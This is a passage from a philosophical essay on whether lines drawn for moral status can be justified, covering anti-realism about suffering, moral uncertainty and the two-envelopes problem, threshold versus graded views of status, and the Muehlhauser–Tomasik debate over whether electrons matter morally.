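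It also usually makes no difference whether the picnic rock is a table. But if a government taxed tables and billed the owner of the beach for every flat rock on it, he and the tax office would need a ruling, and they couldn't work out what it should be just from knowing that the concept is vague. The table comparison shows that we can use a vague concept sensibly and care about the things it applies to, but not that people who disagree about a borderline case have any way to reach agreement.

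Tomasik also argues that a realist would be no better off. He imagines that physicists have discovered a "pain particle" that is present whenever someone suffers. We would still have to decide to care about it, and he doesn't see why that would be less arbitrary than caring about certain patterns of brain activity. This is a fair point about *why* suffering matters, but the particle would help with the disagreement about chickens, because people who already cared about suffering could look for it in chickens.

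### Does agreement need a common truth?

When Johnson asked what makes one definition of consciousness better than another, Tomasik answered that a good definition fits with our feelings of empathy, principles of non-discrimination and knowledge of cognitive science. Tomasik hopes people's views will become more accurate as neuroscience advances. Johnson objects that this hope relies on there being a truth for views to converge on, which Tomasik denies.

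Tomasik can't say that people's views are getting closer to an independent truth about what suffering is, but people can come to agree without one. Speakers of a language agree well enough about which animals are cute because they have similar brains and learned the word from similar examples. Two people who feel empathy for the same reasons may also respond similarly when they learn that an animal nurses its wounds. Their agreement would come from what they have in common, so they would have little reason to expect aliens with different feelings to share it.

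There is some evidence of convergence. The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2025), in *Why is animal consciousness controversial?*, writes that the claim that all vertebrates and many invertebrates have conscious experiences has become less controversial among scientists. He cites the 2024 New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness as a sign of the change. A realist can explain the trend by saying that scientists are discovering who is conscious, while an anti-realist can say that they have learned more about animals and apply similar standards to what they have learned. The trend is little help with simulated brains, for which people have had less chance to develop common standards.

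People could also agree on a process without agreeing on an answer. Taylor doubted that research on consciousness would clarify ethics enough to get people to cooperate, because she thought human preferences were much more complicated than consciousness was likely to be. She suggested that most people might accept a temporary world government that gave society time to reflect and then choose its next form of government. During this process, people could also consider which minds exist, a question she saw as part of working out what a moral theory recommends.

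Agreeing on a fair process seems more achievable than getting Tomasik and Yudkowsky to agree about chickens now. But different processes might lead to different conclusions, and people who can predict the outcome may support whichever process favours their own view. Wei Dai worries that reflection drives people apart. If he is right, a fair process might end with a vote or a compromise instead of agreement.

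### A justification for anything

Johnson also worries about what someone could do with a definition of her own. He lists three claims that he finds in the institute's work:

- Suffering is what is bad.
- It is extremely important to remove what is bad from the universe.
- Nobody can define suffering objectively, so each of us has to define it for herself.

Johnson thinks any two of these are fairly safe together, but all three could justify anything. Suppose someone decides that the motion of gas molecules is a terrible kind of suffering. Since she believes that removing suffering is more important than almost anything else, she may conclude that she should freeze the Earth. If the third claim is true, nobody can show her that her definition is wrong. Johnson says the institute's staff had always been thoughtful and cooperative. One of its researchers replied that they doubted the third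 claim and that none of their papers in progress relied on it.

The third claim doesn't imply that all definitions are equally good. Tomasik would say that a definition that includes gas molecules and excludes children fits badly with our empathy and our principles of non-discrimination. This gives most people a reason to reject it, but perhaps not someone who feels more empathy for gas molecules than for children.

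A realist who is certain that science has shown gas molecules to be in agony can be just as dangerous. She has the same reason to freeze the Earth, and she may be less willing to compromise because she thinks her opponents are ignoring a fact. We could at least hope to prove her wrong, but we might not do so in time. Much of the danger in both cases comes from the second claim, if it means that people may do anything to remove what is bad. Someone who believes she shouldn't kill people for a speculative benefit, or that she should cooperate with people who have different values, can define suffering oddly without threatening anyone.

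### Bees, elephants and a common scale

A person who doesn't know which rule about what to count is right could divide her confidence among several rules, rather than pick one, and choose the action with the highest expected value. But the rule that assigns the largest values can then decide the result, even if she thinks that rule is almost certainly wrong.

Suppose she can spare either one person or a million bees an hour of pain. She is 99% confident that a bee's pain matters a billionth as much as a person's, and thinks there is a 1% chance that it matters equally. If the person's pain is worth 1 under both rules, she should help the bees:

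| | Help the person | Help the bees |
|---|---|---|
| A bee matters a billionth as much (99%) | 1 | 0.001 |
| A bee matters equally (1%) | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected value | 1 | About 10,000 |

But she could just as well have said that one bee's pain is worth 1 under both rules, and asked how much more a person's matters:

| | Help the person | Help the bees |
|---|---|---|
| A bee matters a billionth as much (99%) | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
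| A bee matters equally (1%) | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected value | About 990,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Now she should help the person, although her beliefs haven't changed. Each rule determines only how the two pains compare. Multiplying all of a rule's values by a thousand doesn't change which actions it recommends. To add the two rules, we need to know how much a unit of value under one is worth under the other, and neither rule contains this information.

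Reducing Suffering's *Two Envelopes Problem for Brain Size and Moral Uncertainty* uses two elephants and a human to illustrate the problem. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they all count equally and a 50% chance that an elephant counts a quarter as much as the human. If we fix the value of helping the human at 1, helping both elephants is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. If we instead fix the value of helping both elephants at 1, helping the human is worth 1.25. Whichever option we use as the standard, the other looks better.

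This doesn't happen when the uncertainty is only about facts. Suppose we have decided that pleasure is the number of neurons that fire each second in certain parts of the brain. If we have measured this number in humans but not in elephants, we can average over the possible results for elephants, because we would be counting the same thing in every case.

The same problem affects the water computer calculation, in which a 10% chance that copies count produced nearly all of the expected total. That calculation assumed that the undivided computer's pain is worth −10 whether we count copies or matter. Suppose instead that the pain of the 1,024 thin computers is worth −10 in total under both rules. If copies count, the undivided computer's pain is then worth only about −0.01. Its expected value is 0.1 × (−0.01) + 0.9 × (−10), or about −9, and dividing the computer lowers this only to −10. So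 whether a counting rule that she doubts dominates her decision depends on the scale she chooses.

Someone could try to fix the scale with a pain she knows from experience, such as her own headache. This is a natural choice if she is uncertain about bees and not about herself, and it supports the first table. But some rules about what to count also change how much her own headache matters. If her brain contains spare parts that amount to extra copies of her, a rule that counts copies might make the headache several times worse than she thought.

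Another method is to set the worst possible outcome to 0 and the best to 1 under each rule. In the bee example, the worst outcome is that everyone is in pain and the best is that nobody is. Helping the person has an expected value of about 0.99 and helping the bees about 0.01, so the method favours the rule she finds more likely. In the elephant example, the two choices have equal expected value. Tomasik objects that this method would often favour selfishness, because it is much easier to get close to the best possible outcome for yourself than for all animals. William MacAskill, who wrote *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) with Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, has pointed out that the method doesn't work for theories that have no best or worst outcome.

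Tomasik prefers to imagine a parliament in which each rule has seats in proportion to its probability. The members bargain, and each group can spend its share of the money on its own projects. In the bee example, about 1% of the money might go to bees. The parliament stops a rule from winning just because it uses large numbers, but it is harder to apply to a single choice that can't be divided, such as whether to press a button. *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights* accepts that some ways of averaging across theories are mistaken, but denies that this undermines the Moral Weights Project, which estimates how much the welfare of different animals counts.

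### Where realists and anti-realists part

Realists and anti-realists mean different things by the probability they give a moral rule. According to Reducing Suffering, a realist who gives a rule a 10% chance thinks there is a 10% chance that it is objectively correct. An anti-realist thinks there is a 10% chance that she would adopt it after learning more and thinking harder. If she expects that reflection would leave her free to choose either that rule or another, she has nothing to be uncertain about, and assigning probabilities would be another way of choosing arbitrarily between them.

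For a realist about suffering, a theory that ranks A above B only relative to a code is consistent but unacceptable. She thinks that A either feels better than B or doesn't, and the theory leaves out which. This objection defeats the view that interpretations are a matter of choice, but not every computational theory, since Chalmers may be right that objective conditions determine which computations a system runs. Disagreement worries her less, because a question can have a correct answer even while people disagree about it, as they did for centuries about the distance to the sun.

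An anti-realist has the opposite difficulty. She expects some verdicts to depend on a standard, so Johnson's charge of inconsistency doesn't apply to her as long as she uses the same standard for every decision. But when she and an opponent agree on every fact about chickens, she can't say that the opponent has overlooked anything. She can try to change what the opponent cares about, or they can agree to split money between chickens and humans.

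Realists may have to make the same kind of agreement. Believing that there is a fact about whether chickens suffer doesn't give them a way to find it. Johnson designed his theory to settle such questions, but it can't yet be applied to a chicken's brain. Until someone finds a test that both sides accept, two realists who disagree about whether chickens suffer still have to decide how to treat them.

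## Whether an arbitrary line can be justified to those it leaves out

People who disagree about whether chickens suffer can vote, bargain or split their money, but the chickens can't take part. The beings a line leaves out often have the most to lose from it, and the people who draw it often gain. This makes it dangerous to defend an exclusion by saying that human values are complex.

### An excuse for any exclusion

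A racist could say that his values are complex, that they give great weight to the pain of white people and none to the pain of black people, and that no simple principle explains why. Someone else could say the same about humans and pigs. Knapp (2007) observes in *Equality and Proportionality* that views that rank people as unequal are often morally arbitrary, and that many have supported selfish and very harmful policies.

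The complexity-of-value view neither supports nor rules out a racist theory on which some people's pain counts less because of their skin colour. A theory of value can be very complex and still treat everyone's pain alike, but someone who accepts unexplained details in her account of friendship has to say why she won't accept one about skin colour.

An online essay, *Arguments Against Speciesism*, lists features that people suggest as tests for moral concern, including moral reasoning, the ability to return favours, self-awareness, plans for the future and the capacity to suffer. The last item is "What I care about / feel sympathy or loyalty towards". Unlike the others, it describes the person judging rather than the being judged, so a racist can apply it correctly just by reporting his sympathies honestly.

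The more demanding tests on the list don't separate all humans from other animals. A newborn baby can't reason about morality or return a favour, so a rule that excludes pigs for those reasons also excludes the baby. We could add a clause that includes any member of a species whose adults can usually do these things. But if our only reason for adding it is to get the verdict we wanted, it is no better justified than a clause about race.

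### Why does everyone above the line count equally?

Arneson (1999), in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, imagines that we meet aliens who look like green slime but can reason and make their own choices. It would be wrong to mistreat them merely because they weren't human. This suggests that moral status depends on some mental capacity rather than on species.

Arneson credits the philosopher Peter Singer with two objections to using such a capacity to rank all humans above all animals. The first is that some animals have more of it than some humans, a point Jeremy Bentham made by comparing a full-grown horse to a week-old infant. The second is that humans also differ in how much of it they have. If people count for more than chimpanzees because they reason better, a brilliant person should apparently count for more than an average one. Arneson compares this to a morality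 in which everyone over six feet tall is a first-class citizen. If being taller is better, it is unclear why someone seven feet tall wouldn't have a higher status still.

The political philosopher John Rawls tried to answer this question in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) with what he called a range property. Being inside a circle is an example, because all the points inside it are equally inside, even if some are nearer the centre. Rawls thought being a moral person was also a range property. In his view, everyone with at least a minimum capacity for a sense of justice and for an idea of what is good in life is equally a moral person and is owed equal justice.

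The circle shows that equality above a line makes sense, but it doesn't give us a reason to care about whether a being is inside the circle instead of how far it is from the centre. Arneson objects that Rawls only stipulates that differences above the minimum don't matter, and sees no non-arbitrary place to put the minimum. We could replace the line with a grey area in which a being's status is indeterminate, but he thinks the placement of the grey area would still seem arbitrary.

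Rawls suggested that a greater sense of justice is a matter of luck, like any other natural talent, and so gives nobody a higher status. The philosopher Thomas Christiano (2014) leans towards a similar answer, though he doesn't find it entirely satisfactory. Floris (2023), in *Contingency, arbitrariness, and the basis of moral equality*, objects that reaching the minimum is also a matter of luck. It is then unclear why luck should give a person a higher status than a pig if it can't give one person a higher status than another.

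In *Respect and the Basis of Equality*, Carter (2011) offers a better reason for ignoring differences above the line. He thinks respecting people means treating them as "opaque", paying attention to what they do as agents without measuring the abilities behind it. A clerk at a polling station does something like this when he checks that a voter is old enough but doesn't test how well she understands the budget. Measuring and ranking her would be disrespectful even if the test were accurate.

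According to Floris, this explanation has the right form but doesn't work for children, because adults have to pay close attention to a child's abilities to protect and teach her. It also protects only those already counted as reaching the minimum. To find out whether a pig reaches it, someone has to examine the same abilities that Carter tells us not to measure in people. He describes the minimum as inevitably vague, which may be true, but someone arguing on behalf of pigs would still want to know why it isn't lower.

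In the later *Basic Equality Revisited*, Carter (2021) says that people construct moral and political status and ought to make it depend on the range property. Carter is frank that people draw the line, but everyone who draws it is included by it.

Another way to avoid the problem is to find a property that doesn't come in degrees. Arneson considers Harry Frankfurt's proposal that a person is a being with desires about which of its own desires should move it to act. He imagines two kinds of deer that are almost alike, but one kind, when in heat, briefly wishes to lose its desire to graze. These deer have Frankfurt's property, but hardly anyone would call them persons. So a property can have a sharp boundary and still not matter enough to determine a being's status.

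### A threshold, a scale or no lower limit

Suppose we could measure the relevant capacity on a scale from 0 to 100. These made-up scores show how three rules would treat the same beings:

| | Score | Threshold at 50 | Graded scale that stops at 2 | Graded scale with no lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ben | 60 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A pig | 49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| A snail | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
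| An electron | 0.000001 | 0 | 0 | 0.00000001 |

The threshold gives Ana and Ben equal status and the pig none, although the pig's score is much closer to Ben's than Ben's is to Ana's. The graded scales treat the pig almost as well as Ben, but they also make Ben's headaches count for less than Ana's, which most people would find repugnant. A hybrid rule could give everyone above 50 a status of 1 and use the graded scale below that. Ben would then have twice the pig's status for scoring 11 points higher, but the same status as Ana, who scores 30 points higher than he does.

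Shelly Kagan defends a graded view on which any degree of autonomy gives a being some moral standing, and more autonomy gives it stronger rights. He objects to any sharp cutoff. The recent paper *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* replies that Kagan still needs to say what the smallest amount of autonomy consists of. If autonomy requires choosing between preferences, and choosing requires some memory, he also needs to say how much memory is enough. A natural law explains why water freezes at one temperature and not at a slightly higher one, but no law determines when information processing becomes choice. On this argument, Kagan has only moved the line from "enough autonomy" to "any autonomy."

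The paper concludes that we can't do without arbitrary thresholds, so we should make them matter less. Crossing a line should change a being's status only moderately, and any large difference in status between two beings should depend mainly on how far they are from the line. But if Ben counts for far more than the pig because he is further up the scale, then Ana, who is further up still, should count for more than Ben. The paper argues that no principled view can combine equality among persons with a much higher status for persons than for animals, and it rejects the much higher status.

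Someone who thinks value is complex might answer that both commitments are simply among her values. A curve can rise steeply between the pig and Ben and then go flat without contradiction. But the flat part benefits Ben and the steep part harms the pig, and saying that the curve is complicated doesn't give the pig's advocate a reason for either. Carter's idea of respect might justify the flat part, but the steep part needs a separate justification.

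### Vague lines and unsupported lines

Many philosophers reply to the charge of arbitrariness by saying that the threshold is only vague, like the end of childhood. A voting age of 18 is arbitrary within a range of perhaps 16 to 21, but 3 is clearly too young and 30 too old. The range is justified because people need some judgement to vote well and usually acquire it in their teens. A rule that let people vote once they were 170 centimetres tall would be precise but unjustified.

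A racist has no good reason to use skin colour at all, even in clear cases, so his view would be unjustified even if he could say exactly who is white. By contrast, someone who says that a being must be able to suffer to count morally can be unsure about snails and still have a good reason to include dogs and exclude pebbles.

However, vagueness is a weaker defence when more is at stake. A 17-year-old who can't vote only has to wait a year, whereas a pig on the wrong side of a line stays there for life. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* adds that a grey area has edges too. If the grey area runs from 40 to 60 on the made-up scale and we cautiously give everyone in it full protection, a being that scores 41 is fully protected and one that scores 39 gets no protection, so we have only moved the sharp cutoff to 40.

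Jeff McMahan has proposed an intermediate status for beings in the grey area. The philosopher Rainer Ebert argues that this doesn't solve the problem. If every being between 40 and 60 has a status of a half, status still jumps at both 40 and 60, though each jump is half the size of the original one.

A slope works better than a sharp threshold. Suppose status rises steadily from 0 at 40 to 1 at 60, so that each point on the scale adds only 0.05. Where the slope begins is still arbitrary, but moving its lower end from 40 to 41 changes nobody's status by more than 0.05. If we move a sharp threshold from 40 to 41, a being that scores 40.5 loses all its status. We still need a reason to put the grey area between 40 and 60 instead of between 5 and 25, so a slope helps only if we have already found roughly the right place for the line.

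### Muehlhauser, Tomasik and the table maximiser

In October 2016, Luke Muehlhauser and Brian Tomasik discussed whether there should be any lower limit on what counts morally. Muehlhauser was then a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that was deciding which kinds of beings its grants should help. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Brian Tomasik, October 6, 2016* records that they agreed on a great deal. Both were functionalists, and both expected no sharp line between conscious and unconscious systems, just as there is none between software that recognises faces and software that doesn't.

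Muehlhauser and Tomasik disagreed about systems far below the grey area. Muehlhauser thought that a system has no consciousness unless certain features interact in the right way. Tomasik thought that everything fits the concept of consciousness a little, and that features such as learning from rewards or monitoring one's own thoughts each make a system fit it better. A human might fit the concept 99% and an electron about 0.01%, much as a turtle might fit the concept "mammal" 0.1%.

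Muehlhauser found this a strange way to use concepts. "Furniture" has fuzzy borders, but an electron isn't furniture even to a tiny degree. Nobody would tell a friend who loved contemporary brutalist architecture in Ukraine that she should be a little fond of sea slugs because they are a little like it. He suggested that Tomasik's view was only one case of "pan-everythingism about everything".

Tomasik agreed that people don't ordinarily talk this way, but thought that distant cases matter to an agent that tries to maximise something. For example, a machine built to maximise the number of tables has to decide how much an electron counts as a table. There are so many electrons that if each counted even slightly, together they could outweigh the real tables.

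Suppose an electron counts as 0.01% of a table. An ordinary wooden table contains very roughly 10²⁸ electrons, which together count as 10²⁴ tables. Chopping the table into firewood would then destroy almost none of what the machine values, because the electrons would survive.

The same arithmetic applies to moral concern. Tomasik didn't give a number for an electron's moral weight, but he thought that the roughly 10⁸⁰ electrons in the universe might matter when added together. To be generous to animals, suppose there are 10²⁵ of them, far more than live on Earth, and that each counts as much as a human, with a weight of 1:

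| Weight of one electron | Total for 10⁸⁰ electrons | Compared with all the animals |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁷⁶ | 10⁵¹ times as much |
| 10⁻⁵⁰ | 10³⁰ | 100,000 times as much |
| 10⁻⁵⁵ | 10²⁵ | The same |
| 10⁻⁶⁰ | 10²⁰ | A hundred-thousandth as much |

The animals matter more in total than the electrons only if an electron's moral weight is below 10⁻⁵⁵. Nobody's intuitions can distinguish 10⁻⁵⁰ from 10⁻⁶⁰, yet the result depends on which is right. Weighting interpretations by simplicity also tends to let trivial computations dominate, but here the electrons can dominate through their number alone.

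Tomasik noted that his view might agree with Muehlhauser's in practice if he treated all weights below some very small amount as zero. This would bring back a line, and its position would matter greatly for a large population. Suppose he ignores any weight below 10⁻¹². If 10⁸⁰ particles each have a weight just above that, their total weight is about 10⁶⁸. If each weight is just below it, the total is zero. Crossing the line changes what each particle counts for by only about 10⁻¹², but it changes the total by far more than the moral weight of all animals combined.

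In *Reasons to doubt that suffering is ontologically prevalent*, Magnus Vinding mentions another way to keep the tiny discomforts of electrons from outweighing the suffering of animals through sheer number. Someone could hold that no number of tiny discomforts is worse than one case of extreme suffering. This protects the animals that suffer most, but it requires a line between pains that can add up to something extreme and pains that can't. If we arranged all pains by severity, with only a slight difference between neighbours, that line would have to fall between two pains that felt almost the same.

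Vinding also doubts that electrons suffer at all. Some people have genetic conditions that seem to prevent them from feeling pain, though their brains contain as many electrons as anyone else's. He adds that nobody feels obliged to stay open-minded about whether bacteria want to see Taylor Swift in concert. Suffering is less specific than that wish, but in animals it also seems to depend on particular, complicated brain structures.

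This is good evidence against the view that there is a hidden fact about electrons' pain, but weaker evidence against Tomasik's claim, which is about how we extend a concept. No discovery about brains could show that an electron has no resemblance at all to a conscious being.

Muehlhauser's best reply is that degrees of resemblance shouldn't be added up. Even if a turtle is 0.1% like a mammal, a thousand turtles don't make a mammal. If suffering requires several features working together, a thing with none of them can have exactly zero moral weight, and so can any number of such things. For the same reason, Muehlhauser wouldn't care about a giant lookup table, even if it went through more steps than a brain does.

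He still has to say which features are necessary and when they interact in the right way, and some animals will be borderline cases. But the voting age is vague in the same way, with clear cases on both sides and a reason for the difference. Tomasik himself dislikes the idea that suffering in fundamental physics might dominate his concerns. To some extent he would like to limit them to animals such as complex vertebrates, and in practice he compromises between the two positions.

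### What to say to the one left out

An electron will never ask why it doesn't count morally, but a person can ask on behalf of a pig, and some hypothetical beings could ask for themselves. Someone who thinks value is complex needs an answer for them that a racist couldn't also use to justify excluding people of other races.

A rule against treating beings very differently because of trivial differences isn't enough to rule out racism, because it doesn't specify which traits should affect moral status. A racist will deny that skin colour is trivial. Even if the rule forbids sudden jumps in status, he can satisfy it by letting his concern fall gradually as skin gets darker, so that no small difference in colour makes a large difference in status.

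We also need a reason that connects the feature to the treatment. A dog's inability to follow politics is a good reason not to give it a vote, but not a reason to ignore its burned paw. Skin colour is not a reason to discount someone's pain, since a burn doesn't hurt less on darker skin. *Arguments Against Speciesism* similarly recommends keeping the criteria for when it is wrong to make a being suffer separate from those for when it is wrong to kill it.

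A dispute between Declan Smithies and David Chalmers gives an example of a better reason. Chalmers thinks that every conscious being has moral status. He imagines Vulcans, who have conscious thoughts and sensations but never feel pleasure or displeasure, not even satisfaction at solving a problem. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour on the way to work. Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, answers that it would also be monstrous to destroy a rainforest for convenience, although a rainforest has no welfare of its own. He asks why consciousness matters to moral status, and argues that any good explanation will leave out the Vulcans, because nothing can be good or bad for a being that can't feel pleased or displeased.

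Smithies may be wrong, and a Vulcan could argue with him. But his reason is a claim about her, so she could check whether it is true. She couldn't do that if she were told only "You aren't the sort of thing we care about."

Some of the conditions on valid computation are hard to justify by this standard. Someone who insists on Chalmers's requirement of separate physical parts might exclude a simulated woman because the numbers that make up her neurons move around in memory. If she asks why that matters, their main reason is that the requirement rules out the rock with a clock and a dial, which has nothing to do with her. Unless they can explain why moving the numbers affects what she feels, she can fairly say that a rule meant for rocks has excluded her by accident.

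He could test his answer by imagining himself in her place. Suppose the slime aliens had a mental capacity that humans lack, and told us that our pain didn't count because alien values were complex. We would want to know what the capacity had to do with pain, and we would be suspicious if the rule let the aliens farm us. People have so often drawn lines to suit themselves that an unexplained detail needs much more support when it benefits the person who adds it than when it disadvantages them.

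This doesn't mean she has to persuade every being she leaves out. David Gauthier's contractarianism, which Arneson discusses, tries to give each party a selfish reason to accept its rules. But it offers little to anyone who can't make a serious threat or a useful offer, so it leaves out the pig completely. And if moral claims depend on people's attitudes, her reasons will eventually rest on things she cares about, such as whether someone is in pain, and a being that doesn't care about pain may not be moved by them.

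Someone who draws an arbitrary line can still give reasons in proportion to how much each being is denied. She may have to admit to a being just below the line that it could have been drawn slightly lower, but she can make sure that being gets nearly as much as those just above. She owes a being that gets nothing an explanation of what it lacks and why that matters to what she is withholding, and saying only that value is complex does not explain this.
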